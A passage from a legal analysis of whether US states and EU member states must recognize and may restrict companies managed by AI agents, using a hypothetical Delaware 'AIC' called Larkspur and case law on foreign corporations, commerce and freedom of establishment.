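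Companies engaged in interstate trade were the first to be exempted from this rule. In *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining v. Pennsylvania* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court held that *Paul* did not cover companies that carried on interstate or foreign commerce or worked for the federal government. In *International Textbook Company v. Pigg* (1910), the company sued a customer in Kansas for $79.60. Kansas did not let a foreign company sue until it had filed a detailed statement about itself. The Court held that Kansas could not apply that requirement to interstate business. In 1944 the Court reversed its earlier position and decided that insurance was commerce.

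The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) weakened *Paul* further by guaranteeing equal protection of the laws. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Western & Southern Life Insurance Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1981) explained that a charter was a special favor when legislatures granted charters one at a time. Once general incorporation laws made charters available to anyone who filed the papers, a state could no longer treat the right to do business as a gift with any conditions it liked. The Court left open how far a state may still exclude foreign companies, but held that a state may not burden them more heavily than its own companies unless the difference is rationally related to a legitimate purpose.

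California passed that lenient test in the same case. The state charged an extra tax to insurers from states that taxed California insurers heavily, and the Court accepted this as a way to discourage such taxes. In *Metropolitan Life v. Ward* (1985), however, the Court held that favoring local companies over outside competitors is not in itself a legitimate purpose. A host state could therefore justify a ban on AI managers as a way to keep a human answerable, but not as a way to protect local warehouse owners from a cheaper rival.

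### Interstate contracts and local business

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Allenberg Cotton Co., Inc. v. Pittman* (1974) limits a host state's ability to close its courts to Larkspur AIC. In January 1971, a Mississippi farmer named Pittman agreed to sell his next crop to Allenberg, a cotton merchant in Memphis, Tennessee. Cotton prices rose that year, and Allenberg sued, alleging that Pittman had refused to deliver. Mississippi's supreme court dismissed the case because Allenberg had not registered in the state.

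The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Pittman was to deliver the cotton to a Mississippi warehouse only so that Allenberg could sort it for mills in other states, and the Court treated that stop as part of an interstate sale. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Allenberg had no Mississippi office and bought through an independent broker. Mississippi's refusal to enforce contracts made for interstate commerce violated the Commerce Clause.

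Suppose Larkspur AIC, before it buys any building in the host state, ships 40 refrigerators from Delaware to a restaurant group in the host state, and the group does not pay. Under *Allenberg*, the host state could not dismiss the company's lawsuit for failure to register. Dismissing the lawsuit because an AI manages the company would have the same effect on interstate trade, but no court has weighed that reason. The company would still have the better argument, since a customer who has received the refrigerators gains nothing from the ban except a way to avoid paying.

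Owning the warehouse and employing people to load trucks would put Larkspur AIC in the position of Eli Lilly, an Indiana drug maker that the Court contrasted with Allenberg. Lilly had an office in New Jersey with 18 salaried employees who promoted its products. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court let New Jersey require Lilly to register before suing there, because the company did local business as well as interstate business. Larkspur could not avoid this rule by suing in a federal court in the host state. The Supreme Court held in *Woods v. Interstate Realty* (1949) that if a company's failure to register bars it from a state's courts, it cannot bring the same state-law claim in a federal court there.

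Neither *Allenberg* nor the Lilly case decided whether a state that may demand registration may also refuse it. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in *Allenberg*, would have judged the burden on trade by what a company had to do to comply, which in Mississippi was to file a form and pay a fee of $20 to $500. To comply with a ban on AI managers, an AIC would have to give up the feature that defines it, so even on Rehnquist's approach, refusing registration is a more serious burden than requiring it. He also valued registration because it let local people learn who financed and controlled a company. A host state would have a strong legal basis for requiring Larkspur AIC to disclose who could change or switch off its agent.

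### Regulating another state's companies

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over interstate trade. Courts infer from it that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has not acted, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down laws that discriminate against out-of-state business. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they normally uphold a law that treats everyone alike unless its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

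The Supreme Court applied these ideas to company law in two takeover cases from the 1980s. *Dormancy and Delaware*, an unsigned January 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes them as the Court's only substantive discussions of the internal affairs doctrine. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a Delaware company based in Connecticut offered to buy the shares of an Illinois company. Illinois regulated such offers, including offers for companies formed elsewhere if Illinois residents owned at least 10% of the shares. The Court struck the law down because its burden on interstate takeovers outweighed Illinois's interest. It added that a sale of shares to an outsider is not an internal affair.

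*CTS v. Dynamics* (1987) upheld an Indiana law, applied only to Indiana corporations, that required a buyer of a large block of shares to get the other shareholders' approval before voting those shares. The Court approved of a system in which a corporation is "organized under, and governed by, the law of a single jurisdiction". Larkspur AIC would quote that phrase, since a host state's ban would subject its choice of manager to two states' laws. But *CTS* upheld a home state's power over its own corporations and did not strike down a host state's law. The U.S. Supreme Court has never treated the internal affairs doctrine as a constitutional rule, though Delaware's supreme court has.

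*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made the argument harder to win. California banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, but argued that the Constitution almost always forbids a state from controlling business beyond its borders. The Court rejected that theory, and a divided majority also rejected the claim that California's law failed the *Pike* test.

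*Dormancy and Delaware* argues that *Ross* exposes the internal affairs doctrine to attack. If an evenhanded law can reshape pig farming in Iowa, another might reshape how Delaware companies are managed. The note contends that even the Illinois law in *MITE* would survive today. Its most relevant example for an AI ban is a hypothetical California law that sets job or education qualifications for directors of every company headquartered in the state. A requirement that managers be human is a qualification of this kind. The note also questions whether a state's judges would protect Delaware's interests by striking down their own legislature's laws.

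The note is persuasive about that hypothetical law but overstates its argument about *MITE*. Six justices in *Ross* kept the *Pike* test for laws that do not discriminate, although they disagreed about whether the pork producers could meet it. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion also distinguished *MITE* as involving a law that directly regulated transactions outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. The Constitution may therefore still forbid that kind of law.

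This distinction would help a court decide how far an AI ban may reach. If the host state forbids AI agents to run warehouses within its borders, it regulates local activity, as California regulated local sales. Larkspur Holdings could comply by hiring a person to run the warehouse or by buying it through an ordinary LLC, while the AI kept managing the business in Delaware. But if the host state declares the agent's appointment void for all purposes, it claims to decide who may sign a lease in Delaware or borrow from a bank in New York. That law is much closer to the one in *MITE*. The Ohio bill's rule that any appointment of an AI manager "is void" would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if a court read it to cover only Ohio business.

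### Bans on all AI managers and bans on foreign ones

After *Ross*, whether a ban treats local and out-of-state companies alike matters more than how severe it is. The Ohio bill would forbid AI managers in any company, so an Ohio LLC and a Delaware AIC would face the same rule. A challenger would have to show that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the benefit of human management. The Supreme Court has not struck down a state law on that ground in decades, according to *Dormancy and Delaware*.

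If the host state instead let local companies appoint AI managers but refused to register foreign companies that had them, it would have to prove that it had a legitimate purpose unrelated to protecting local business, and that no evenhanded rule would achieve it. States rarely succeed. Maine did in *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), which upheld its ban on imported baitfish, because the fish could carry parasites into its lakes and nobody had a reliable way to inspect them. A state couldn't justify treating foreign companies' AI managers differently in this way, because a local company and a Delaware company could license the same agent from the same developer.

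A law that banned "artificial intelligence companies" by name would be harder to classify. If only Delaware formed AICs, the ban would affect only Delaware companies, but a state does not discriminate merely by prohibiting a product that only one state's businesses sell. A court would look at whether local companies may operate in a similar way. If the host state let its own LLCs bind themselves to follow an algorithm through their operating agreements, the ban would look like protection for those LLCs. If the state forbade both arrangements, Larkspur AIC would have a weak claim of discrimination.

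After *Ezrasons*, a legislature has good reason to mention foreign companies expressly, but a statute that mentions only foreign companies risks a discrimination claim. A careful legislature would therefore cover "every company, wherever formed" and apply the same penalty to all of them.

### What the farmland cases allow

Restrictions on corporate farming are the closest model tested in court for a ban on AI-controlled landowners, because they also target a type of owner rather than what the owner grows. In *Asbury Hospital v. Cass County* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law, passed by North Dakota's voters in 1932, that gave corporations ten years to sell farmland they did not need for their business. The hospital, a Minnesota nonprofit, had already acquired farmland in the state when a borrower defaulted on a mortgage. If a company kept such land past the deadline, the county could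 take it, auction it within a year and give the company the proceeds, less expenses.

The hospital objected that it could not sell the land for as much as it had lent. The Court answered that due process requires a fair chance to obtain the land's current value, not a guarantee of the owner's original investment. Part of the opinion rested on a state's power to exclude foreign companies, a power that *Western & Southern* later put in doubt. But North Dakota's law applied to both domestic and foreign corporations, so the result does not depend on that power.

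Under *Asbury*, the host state's attorney general could probably force Larkspur AIC to sell its warehouse if a clear statute barred both local and foreign AI-managed companies from owning land. The state would have to allow a reasonable time for the sale and let the company keep the proceeds. The case does not support a law that confiscates the building without payment or voids the original sale from the outset. The hospital did not invoke the Commerce Clause, so *Asbury* also leaves open the major question of whether that clause would bar a forced sale.

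Later challengers did, and won. In 1998 South Dakota's voters amended the state constitution to keep most corporations out of farming, with an exception for family farms. A federal appeals court struck the amendment down in *South Dakota Farm Bureau v. Hazeltine* (2003). The court found intent to discriminate against outsiders in the drafters' records and in official campaign material warning that profits would flow to distant corporations. In *Jones v. Gale* (2006), the same court struck down a similar ban in Nebraska's constitution. Nebraska exempted family companies if a family member lived on the farm or worked there daily, and the court held that this favored people who lived in or near the state.

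*Hazeltine* shows why supporters of an AI ban should be careful about what they say in public. A sponsor who talks about accountability helps the state's lawyers, but a promise to keep Delaware's AI-managed companies from taking local profits helps Larkspur's. *Jones* shows that exceptions to a ban also need care. A host state could require a human to review each land purchase by an AI-managed company, but it would repeat Nebraska's mistake if it required that person to live in the state.

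### Full faith and credit for statutes

Article IV of the Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the "public acts, records, and judicial proceedings" of every other state. Larkspur AIC could invoke this clause because a Delaware statute is a public act, but the clause does not always require other states to apply that statute. States' statutes often conflict, and if the clause required complete obedience, each state would have to apply the other's law instead of its own. The Supreme Court therefore lets a state apply its own law when it has significant contacts with the dispute that give it a real interest in the outcome. *Allstate v. Hague* (1981) shows how easily a state can meet this test. The Court let Minnesota apply its insurance law to a policy issued in Wisconsin to a Wisconsin man who died in an accident there, partly because he had worked in Minnesota.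 A host state with Larkspur's warehouse, employees and neighbors would have much stronger contacts.

The Supreme Court has given company law more protection than other statutes. In *Broderick v. Rosner* (1935), New York's banking superintendent ordered the shareholders of a failed New York bank to contribute toward its debts. A New Jersey statute effectively kept the superintendent from suing shareholders who lived in New Jersey. The Court held that New Jersey had to hear the lawsuit, because people who buy shares in a New York company accept the obligations that New York attaches to them.

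*Broderick* would help a creditor who wanted another state's court to enforce an AIC owner's duty to add capital. Larkspur Holdings would argue further that if other states must respect an owner's obligations under home state law, they must also respect that law's limits on those obligations. That argument is reasonable against a lender who chose to deal with the company, but weaker against the injured truck driver, who never accepted Delaware's rules.

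A Delaware certificate of formation is an official record, so another state should accept it as proof that Delaware formed the company on a certain date. But the certificate does not determine what the company may do outside Delaware.

### Full faith and credit for judgments

The clause is far stricter about court judgments. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), two Mississippi men had gambled on cotton prices, which was a crime in Mississippi and created debts that its courts would not enforce. An arbitrator awarded money to one of them, who found the other visiting Missouri, sued him there and won after the Missouri court excluded evidence that the deal was illegal. The Supreme Court required Mississippi to enforce the judgment, although the Missouri court had misunderstood Mississippi's law and the debt was contrary to Mississippi's policy.

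A state cannot avoid this duty by closing its courts to such claims. Illinois tried this with an Alabama wrongful-death judgment, and the Supreme Court rejected the attempt in *Kenney v. Supreme Lodge* (1920). So if Larkspur AIC won a money judgment in Delaware, a host state would have to enforce it even if an AI agent had negotiated the contract and the host state banned AI managers. The host state could no longer invoke the public policy exception, which might have defeated the same claim before judgment.

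*Baker v. General Motors* (1998) confirmed that states cannot refuse to honor each other's judgments on general public policy grounds, but it set two limits on what those judgments can do. Ronald Elwell, a former General Motors engineer, had agreed to a Michigan court order that barred him from testifying against the company. The Baker family wanted his testimony in a Missouri lawsuit about a fatal car fire. The Supreme Court held that Elwell could testify, because Michigan could not control what evidence Missouri's courts heard in a lawsuit brought by people who had no part in the Michigan case. The Court also noted that one state's courts cannot use a judgment to carry out an official act that belongs to another state. It cited *Fall v. Eastin* (1909), in which a Washington court had tried to transfer land in Nebraska by having its own officer sign the deed.

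A Delaware court could order the seller to sign a new deed to the warehouse, but it could not itself change the host state's land records. If Larkspur Holdings obtained a Delaware judgment that the AI agent was its lawful manager, the judgment would not bind the attorney general, the second buyer or the injured driver unless they had taken part in the case.

### The exclusive Delaware forum

These rules make the AIC's choice of court important. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, a business that enters a transaction with an AIC after receiving the required disclosures is "deemed to have consented" to jurisdiction in Delaware, even if it signs nothing. It is also deemed to have agreed that only the Court of Chancery may hear disputes about the transaction. If this works, an AIC could take its contract disputes to a court that accepts AI managers and then enforce the judgments in states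 that do not.

Suppose the local company that sold the warehouse hid a failing roof. Larkspur AIC sues it in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the seller ignores the case, and the court awards Larkspur $200,000. When Larkspur asks the host state's courts to enforce the judgment, the seller may still argue that Delaware never had jurisdiction over it. If the seller is right, no other state has to enforce the judgment. Otherwise, the host state must enforce it, and the seller can no longer dispute the roof's condition.

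If a more cautious seller appeared in Delaware to contest jurisdiction, argued the point fully and lost, it could not reopen the question at home. In *Durfee v. Duke* (1963), the Supreme Court applied that rule even to land. It held that Missouri had to accept a Nebraska court's finding that a piece of river bottom lay in Nebraska and therefore within the court's jurisdiction.

### Whether the consent would bind an outsider

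The Constitution's guarantee of due process protects people and companies from having to defend themselves in a state with which they have too little connection, but they can give up that protection by consenting. Courts readily find consent in a contract. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced a clause on a cruise ticket that required a couple from Washington State to litigate in Florida. If the seller signed the warehouse contract with a Chancery clause in it, Delaware would almost certainly have jurisdiction. Larkspur AIC should therefore ask for the clause instead of relying on the statute.

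Consent by statute is less certain. The Supreme Court allowed a version of it by five votes to four in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023). Pennsylvania treated a foreign company's registration as consent to any lawsuit there, and Norfolk Southern had registered and ran trains across the state. But the warehouse seller has filed nothing in Delaware and may never have been there. Its only relevant act was to sell a building in its own state after reading a notice.

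Delaware has more experience with the directors and shareholders of its companies. In *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Delaware could not claim jurisdiction over out-of-state directors merely because Delaware law treated their shares as located there. Delaware then passed a statute under which directors consent to the jurisdiction of its courts by accepting the position, and Delaware courts upheld it. *Strengthening the Internal Affairs Doctrine* (Meyer, 2022) discusses a similar case in which Daniel Grove, a shareholder and former employee of the e-cigarette maker Juul, wanted to inspect its records under California law. Juul was based in San Francisco but formed in Delaware, and its charter required disputes over internal affairs to be heard in Delaware courts. The Court of Chancery held in 2020 that Delaware law governed Grove's inspection rights and that he had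 to enforce them in Delaware.

Directors and shareholders choose to join a Delaware company and can read its charter first. The same reasoning supports another provision of the draft, under which an AIC's owner and the owner's individual representative consent to Delaware jurisdiction. That reasoning is harder to apply to an outsider who sells the company a warehouse.

A court would probably accept the deemed consent if the seller received a clear notice before committing, understood that it could decline and chose to continue. It helps that the clause never applies to individual consumers. The case for consent would be much weaker if the AI agent sent the disclosure in the middle of a long message, or after the seller had spent money preparing for the sale. Without valid consent, Delaware would have to rely on the seller's other connections to the state, and a single contract with a Delaware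 company about land elsewhere might well not be enough.

Even valid consent would not require other states to treat Delaware's jurisdiction as exclusive. Alabama once required injured workers to bring certain claims only in Alabama courts. In *Tennessee Coal v. George* (1914), the Supreme Court let a Georgia court hear such a claim because a state cannot create a right to sue and then stop other states' courts from enforcing it. The warehouse seller could therefore sue Larkspur AIC at home. The host state's judges might enforce the Chancery clause as part of the bargain, or reject it as an attempt to escape local law. If both courts went ahead, the first final judgment would normally bind the parties in the other case.

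### Companies from outside the United States

An ownerless company formed abroad would lack much of this protection. The Full Faith and Credit Clause does not cover foreign countries, so an American state need not treat their statutes or judgments as it treats Delaware's. Many states have adopted a uniform act on foreign money judgments that lets a court refuse enforcement on public policy grounds. The ownerless company could not use a judgment from its home country to get around a ban the way Larkspur AIC could use one from Chancery.

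The company could still invoke the Commerce Clause, which also covers trade with foreign nations. Courts apply it more strictly to foreign trade, where they also consider whether a state or local law prevents the United States from speaking with one voice. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers partly for that reason. A ban aimed at companies from one small country might raise that problem, but a ban on AI control of warehouses that applied equally to local and foreign companies probably would not.

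A treaty could give a foreign company a stronger claim than any it has under the Constitution alone, because treaties override state law. The 1954 treaty between the United States and Germany requires each country to recognize the other's companies. If an AI system ran a German company through a human director who followed its instructions, an American state could not deny that the company existed, although it might still restrict what the company did. The ownerless company would need a similar treaty between the United States and its home country.

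An ownerless company would also face the question of whether the Fourteenth Amendment protects it, which Larkspur AIC could largely avoid. The amendment protects "persons", which the Supreme Court has long read to include corporations, and a state cannot escape it by declaring in its own code that a company is not a person. But in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about a federal statute on religious freedom, the Court explained that the law extends rights to corporations to protect the people associated with them. Larkspur AIC has two people behind it, but an ownerless company may have only employees and creditors, and a court might think the state can protect them better by winding the company up.

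### What Congress could change

The dormant Commerce Clause limits states only where Congress has not authorized their actions. In *Western & Southern*, the Court held that the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which left insurance to the states, removed any Commerce Clause objection to California's tax on foreign insurers. An AI-managed insurer would be unable to raise that objection today for the same reason. Congress could likewise authorize states to exclude foreign AICs, even if they let their own operate.

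Recent federal efforts have mostly aimed to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. It would have spared state laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, so it might have left Delaware's AIC statute in force while blocking enforcement of another state's ban on AI managers.

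In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. His executive order also called for legislation to replace conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, and *Ross* would make it hard for the task force to overturn an evenhanded ban on AI managers. James Comer's inquiry into Delaware's plan shows that some members of Congress worry about permissive state laws as well as restrictive ones.

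A federal statute would help Larkspur AIC only if it covered companies as well as software. If Congress barred states from regulating "AI systems", a host state could argue that refusing to register a company is a matter of company law. Larkspur would reply that the state refused only because of the software. To settle the point, Congress would have to specify whether a state may consider a company's AI manager when deciding whether to admit the company.

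## Freedom of establishment in the European Union

The EU treaties require member states to recognize companies formed in other member states, so a state cannot withhold this recognition as it might withhold comity. The duty comes from the freedom of establishment, the right of people and companies from one member state to set up a business in another. This freedom overrides conflicting national statutes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of the treaties bind national courts, has applied it even to companies that did no business where they were formed. But it protects only companies formed under a member state's law, so Larkspur AIC could benefit only through a subsidiary formed in a member state.

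### Which companies have the right

Article 49 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits restrictions on establishment, including restrictions on opening branches and subsidiaries. Article 54 extends this protection to companies that were formed under a member state's law and have their registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the Union. An Irish company with its registered office in Dublin therefore qualifies wherever its AI manager is thought to be. An agreement with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway gives their companies much the same freedom.

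Larkspur AIC fails the first condition because it was formed under Delaware law, and buying a warehouse in Leipzig would not change that. In Germany it could still rely on the 1954 treaty with the United States. Elsewhere in the Union, its recognition would depend on national law and on any treaty between that country and the United States.

The ownerless company in the running example also comes from outside the Union. Even if a member state chartered such a company, an opponent could argue that Article 54 excludes it as "non-profit-making" because nobody receives its profits. The exclusion is probably better read as covering bodies that do not trade for gain, whatever happens to the surplus. The CJEU has not had to decide this for a company without owners.

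### Restricting a company and denying that it exists

In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple formed a company in England with capital of £100. The company never traded there. Denmark required comparable companies to have capital of at least 200,000 kroner, and its companies office refused to register a Danish branch because the branch would carry on the company's entire business. The CJEU held that the refusal violated the freedom of establishment, and that choosing the member state whose company law suits the founders best is not in itself an abuse.

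The court allowed that a state may sometimes restrict establishment, and applied a test it had set out in an earlier case about a German lawyer working in Milan. A restriction is lawful only if it meets four conditions:

1. The state applies it without discrimination.
2. It serves an overriding reason in the general interest, such as protecting creditors.
3. It is suitable for achieving that aim.
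4. It goes no further than necessary.

Denmark's refusal to register Centros's branch was neither a suitable nor a necessary way to protect creditors. Denmark would have registered the branch if Centros had also traded in England, although Danish creditors would have been just as exposed. Creditors could also see that they were dealing with an English company. Denmark could have used milder measures, such as letting public authorities demand security for what the company owed them.

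Many AI bans would have difficulty meeting the third condition. In *Hartlauer* (2009), a case about dental clinics in Austria, the CJEU held that a restriction is suitable only if the state pursues its aim consistently. A ban that covered foreign companies managed by AI but not local ones run by nominees could be challenged as inconsistent.

*Überseering* (2002) concerned a company's existence more directly. A Dutch private company sued a German builder over defective renovation work on its property in Düsseldorf. By then two Germans had bought all the company's shares, and the German courts concluded that its real seat had moved to Germany and that it therefore lacked the legal capacity to sue.

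The CJEU accepted that protecting creditors, minority shareholders, employees or the tax authorities might justify some restrictions on a company. But those aims could not justify denying the legal capacity of a company validly formed in another member state, which would be "an outright negation" of its freedom of establishment. Germany had to respect the capacity that the company had under Dutch law.

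This distinction is the main obstacle to refusing recognition inside the Union. A member state might be able to require a human supervisor at a Dutch company's warehouse, but it could not let the builder escape a lawsuit by declaring that the company does not exist.

*Inspire Art* (2003) dealt with a less drastic response. An English company sold art from Amsterdam, and its only director lived in The Hague. A Dutch statute required such companies to register as "formally foreign" and to have the minimum capital of a Dutch company. Until they complied, their directors were personally liable for company debts. The CJEU rejected the capital and liability rules. It also rejected the "formally foreign" label, because an EU directive listed what a state could make a foreign company's branch disclose, and the Netherlands could not add to the list.

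A host state therefore could not simply require branches of AI-managed companies to put a warning on their letterhead, even though a warning is milder than a ban. It would do better to regulate everyone who uses an AI agent in trade, including individuals and local companies, because such a rule would not impose special disclosure duties on foreign branches.

### Letterbox companies and abuse

Freedom of establishment does not protect fraud, and *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006) is the leading case on companies that exist only on paper. Cadbury Schweppes, a British group, had two subsidiaries in Dublin that paid tax at 10%, and Britain taxed the parent company on their profits. The CJEU held that seeking a lower tax rate was not an abuse. A state could act only against "wholly artificial arrangements" designed to escape its tax, and it had to rely on objective evidence, such as whether the subsidiary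 had premises, staff and equipment.

A company run by software may have little of that evidence. An AI agent running on rented servers could earn millions trading spare parts, with no office or employees. A court that applied the list mechanically would wrongly treat such a company as artificial because it is automated. The test should be whether the company carries on a real business, and one that stores refrigerators in Leipzig plainly does. A company whose only function is to serve as a director of another company would be easier to call artificial.

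*Polbud* (2017) made it easier to change a company's governing law. A Polish company wanted to become a Luxembourg company by moving its registered office, but Poland would not remove it from the register until it liquidated. The CJEU held that the company could convert if it met Luxembourg's conditions, even if it moved none of its business there. It also held that requiring every such company to liquidate was disproportionate. By the same reasoning, a company could convert from the law of a member state that bans AI managers to the law of one that allows them, and keep its operations in the first state.

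A 2019 directive now regulates these conversions. Authorities in the state the company is leaving must block a conversion meant to evade the law for abusive or fraudulent purposes. Supporters of an AI ban would say this rule covers a company that converts to escape the ban. *Centros* and *Polbud* suggest they would need more evidence than the company's choice of a more permissive law.

### The law that governs a manager's powers

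The most useful precedent for AI managers is *Edil Work 2* (2024). An Italian company had moved its registered office to Luxembourg, but its business still centered on a castle near Rome. Its director gave broad powers to an outsider, who transferred the castle to another company. The Luxembourg company later sued to undo the transfer, arguing that the outsider's appointment was invalid under Italian company law, which Italy applied to foreign companies whose main business was in Italy.

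The CJEU held that Italy could not apply its law as a general rule to the management of companies with their registered office in another member state and their main business in Italy. Italy's rule was much milder than Germany's in *Überseering*, because Italy had not denied that the company existed. It still failed because it covered every such company, whether or not creditors, minority shareholders or employees were at risk. The court also refused to presume that a company was abusing its freedom of establishment merely because its registered office and business were in different countries.

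If a member state's law validly lets software direct a company, *Edil Work 2* suggests that another member state cannot void the appointment merely because the company does most of its business there. Courts would be more likely to uphold a rule aimed at a demonstrated danger, such as one requiring human approval before software orders a worker to handle toxic chemicals.

Host states also have more freedom to regulate managers' conduct than to restrict who can be a manager. In *Kornhaas* (2015), an English company with its business in Germany became insolvent, and German law required its director to repay about €110,000 that the company had paid out afterward. The CJEU found no restriction on establishment, because the rule did not affect the company's formation or its right to set up in Germany. This kind of liability is much less useful if the manager is software with no assets.

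### Public policy and the laser game

Article 52 of the treaty separately allows states to restrict establishment on grounds of public policy, public security or public health. Unlike the four-part test, it can justify treating foreigners differently. The CJEU reads it narrowly and has final authority over its limits, so a measure that satisfies a national court's own public policy test may still fail. There must be "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society", and the measure must be proportionate.

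*Omega* (2004) is the best precedent for an AI ban. A German company ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser devices at targets, including some fixed to other players' jackets. The equipment came from a British firm, and the game was lawful in Britain. The Bonn authorities banned the version in which players shot at people because they considered that "playing at killing" offended human dignity. The CJEU upheld the ban, holding that Germany could protect its constitutional conception of human dignity even if other member states did not share it.

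A member state could therefore defend an AI ban without showing that the rest of the Union agreed. It might argue that people should not have to take orders from software, or lose their jobs because of it, unless a human is accountable for the decision. EU law gives this argument some support. The General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, and the AI Act of 2024 provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used to hire and supervise workers.

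But those rules protect individuals from particular decisions, so they would support a ban on firing employees by algorithm much better than a ban on choosing refrigerators by algorithm. The Bonn order was also narrow, since it prohibited only one version of one game and the company could go on offering others. Nothing in *Omega* suggests that Germany could have refused to recognize the British supplier.

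The CJEU has been less willing to accept restrictions that protect more ordinary interests. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), Hungary blocked a Hungarian company from buying a local quarry business because the buyer was indirectly owned by a Bermudan company, through companies in Germany and Luxembourg. Hungary said it was protecting the supply of gravel, sand and clay. The CJEU did not consider this a fundamental interest of society and found the refusal unlawful. A government that banned AI-managed companies from storing restaurant equipment would have to show a much more serious risk than a threat to the supply of gravel.

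States have more freedom to restrict companies in sensitive trades. In 2009 the CJEU let Germany reserve the ownership of pharmacies to pharmacists, although a Dutch company, DocMorris, had already obtained a license to run one in Saarbrücken. The ruling did not change DocMorris's status as a Dutch company. In December 2024 the court let Germany keep purely financial investors out of law firms. In both cases Germany was concerned that profit would override professional judgment. A state could argue that software lacks a pharmacist's training, independence and personal accountability, and exclude AI-managed companies from the same trades.

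### Burri's argument for compulsory recognition

*Free Movement of Algorithms* (Burri 2017) makes the fullest argument that EU law protects AI-run companies. Burri, one of Bayern's co-authors on European company law, starts from companies built by Bayern's method. The paper argues that if such a company is valid in one member state, the others must recognize it under *Centros*, *Überseering* and *Daily Mail*, a 1988 case that described companies as creations of national law. The software itself does not need to become a person. In a summary of the argument, Burri doubts that the Union had the power to create the "e-personhood" for robots that a European Parliament report suggested in May 2016, or that its members would agree to it.

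According to Burri, a host state may take measures against an AI-run company only if no human controls it, because the state might then be unable to enforce its criminal law. The state could require the company to name a responsible person in a register or on its letterhead. Refusing to recognize the company would be unlawful because it would violate the freedom of establishment, do little to enforce the law, and go further than enforcement requires.

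Burri is probably right about recognition. *Überseering* supports the conclusion almost directly, and *Edil Work 2*, decided seven years after Burri wrote, strengthens it. A host state's best reply is that the Court in *Überseering* rejected only general-interest aims such as protecting creditors and did not rule on the separate public policy ground in Article 52 of the treaty. That ground remains open in principle, but a measure under it must still be proportionate, and refusing recognition is hard to defend when milder sanctions are available.

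Burri's limit on other measures is harder to accept. States may restrict a business because of what it does or who should be trusted to do it, even when a responsible person is easy to identify. The Bonn authorities banned the laser game for reasons other than being unable to find anyone to prosecute, and human beings controlled DocMorris. A member state might therefore restrict some activities of a company like the AIC, even though its owner could replace the AI agent at any time.

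Requiring a company to name a responsible person also raises problems. If the duty applied only to branches of foreign companies, it could fail for the same reason as the Dutch label in *Inspire Art*, although a state could avoid this by putting the duty in its general criminal or safety law. The more serious problem is that criminal guilt usually requires fault. A person who lends their name to an ownerless company but cannot stop its algorithm is either innocent or punished for something they could not prevent. The requirement would work better if the named person had to be able to switch the system off, but the company would then no longer be free of human control.

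The case law on abuse gives host states only modest help. Forming an ownerless company in one member state to run a warehouse in another is not an abuse just because the second state would never have chartered it. A court could act on evidence that the founder used the company to hide stolen money, but it could probably do the same if a human had run the company.

Burri's argument also depends on a member state treating such a company as valid. When Burri wrote, founders in the Union could still look to the United Kingdom's limited liability partnership. Since Brexit, they would have to find another member state with flexible rules. None seems to have tried to attract these companies, and earlier experience suggests that few may do so. Doré found in 2014 that the CJEU's rulings had made competition for company charters possible in Europe but had not produced a "Delaware of Europe".

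### A Dutch subsidiary for Larkspur

Larkspur AIC could try to reach Leipzig through the Netherlands. It would form a BV, own all its shares and become its only director, since Dutch law lets one company direct another. The AI agent that manages Larkspur AIC would then manage the BV too, and no human being would hold office in either company. (Delaware's sandbox committee would presumably have to approve, and the AIC's disclosures would still apply to its own dealings.)

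The BV would have the freedom of establishment even though its owner is American. Under Article 54, this freedom depends on the law under which a company was formed and its presence in the Union, not on who owns it. In *Xella*, the buyer could rely on the freedom even though its ultimate owner was in Bermuda. Germany would have to recognize the BV, as it had to recognize the Dutch company in *Überseering*. Under *Edil Work 2*, Germany would also have trouble requiring a BV's managing director to be human, as a GmbH's must be, just because the BV had its main business in Leipzig.

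The weak point is in the Netherlands. A notary must execute the deed that forms a BV, and might hesitate on learning that a company run by an AI agent would be its director. A Dutch court would also have to accept that Larkspur AIC is a legal person able to serve as a director. It probably would, because Dutch law follows the incorporation theory, but the Dutch public policy exception would still apply. Dutch law also makes the directors of a corporate director liable alongside it. For the BV, liability would fall on Larkspur AIC and then on its AI agent, which cannot pay. A Dutch court might hold Larkspur Holdings liable instead, or decide that the legislature never meant a company like Larkspur AIC to be a director.

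If that happened, Larkspur could instead use a GmbH run by a nominee. Germany would not have to decide whether to recognize the GmbH, because it would be a German company.

### The proposed EU-wide company

The European Commission's *28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026), proposed on March 18, would create the EU Inc., a limited liability company available in every member state under largely common rules. These rules would form a "28th regime" alongside the 27 national ones. Founders using a standard template could register online within 48 hours for no more than €100.

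The proposal would write recognition into legislation. Under Article 3, an EU Inc. would have legal personality under the law of the state where it registers, and the other member states would have to recognize it. A certificate from the register would be sufficient evidence throughout the Union that the company had been formed. The company would need to have its registered office in the Union, along with either its central administration or its principal place of business. A company with an AI manager could meet the second requirement by having its principal place of business at a warehouse in the Union.

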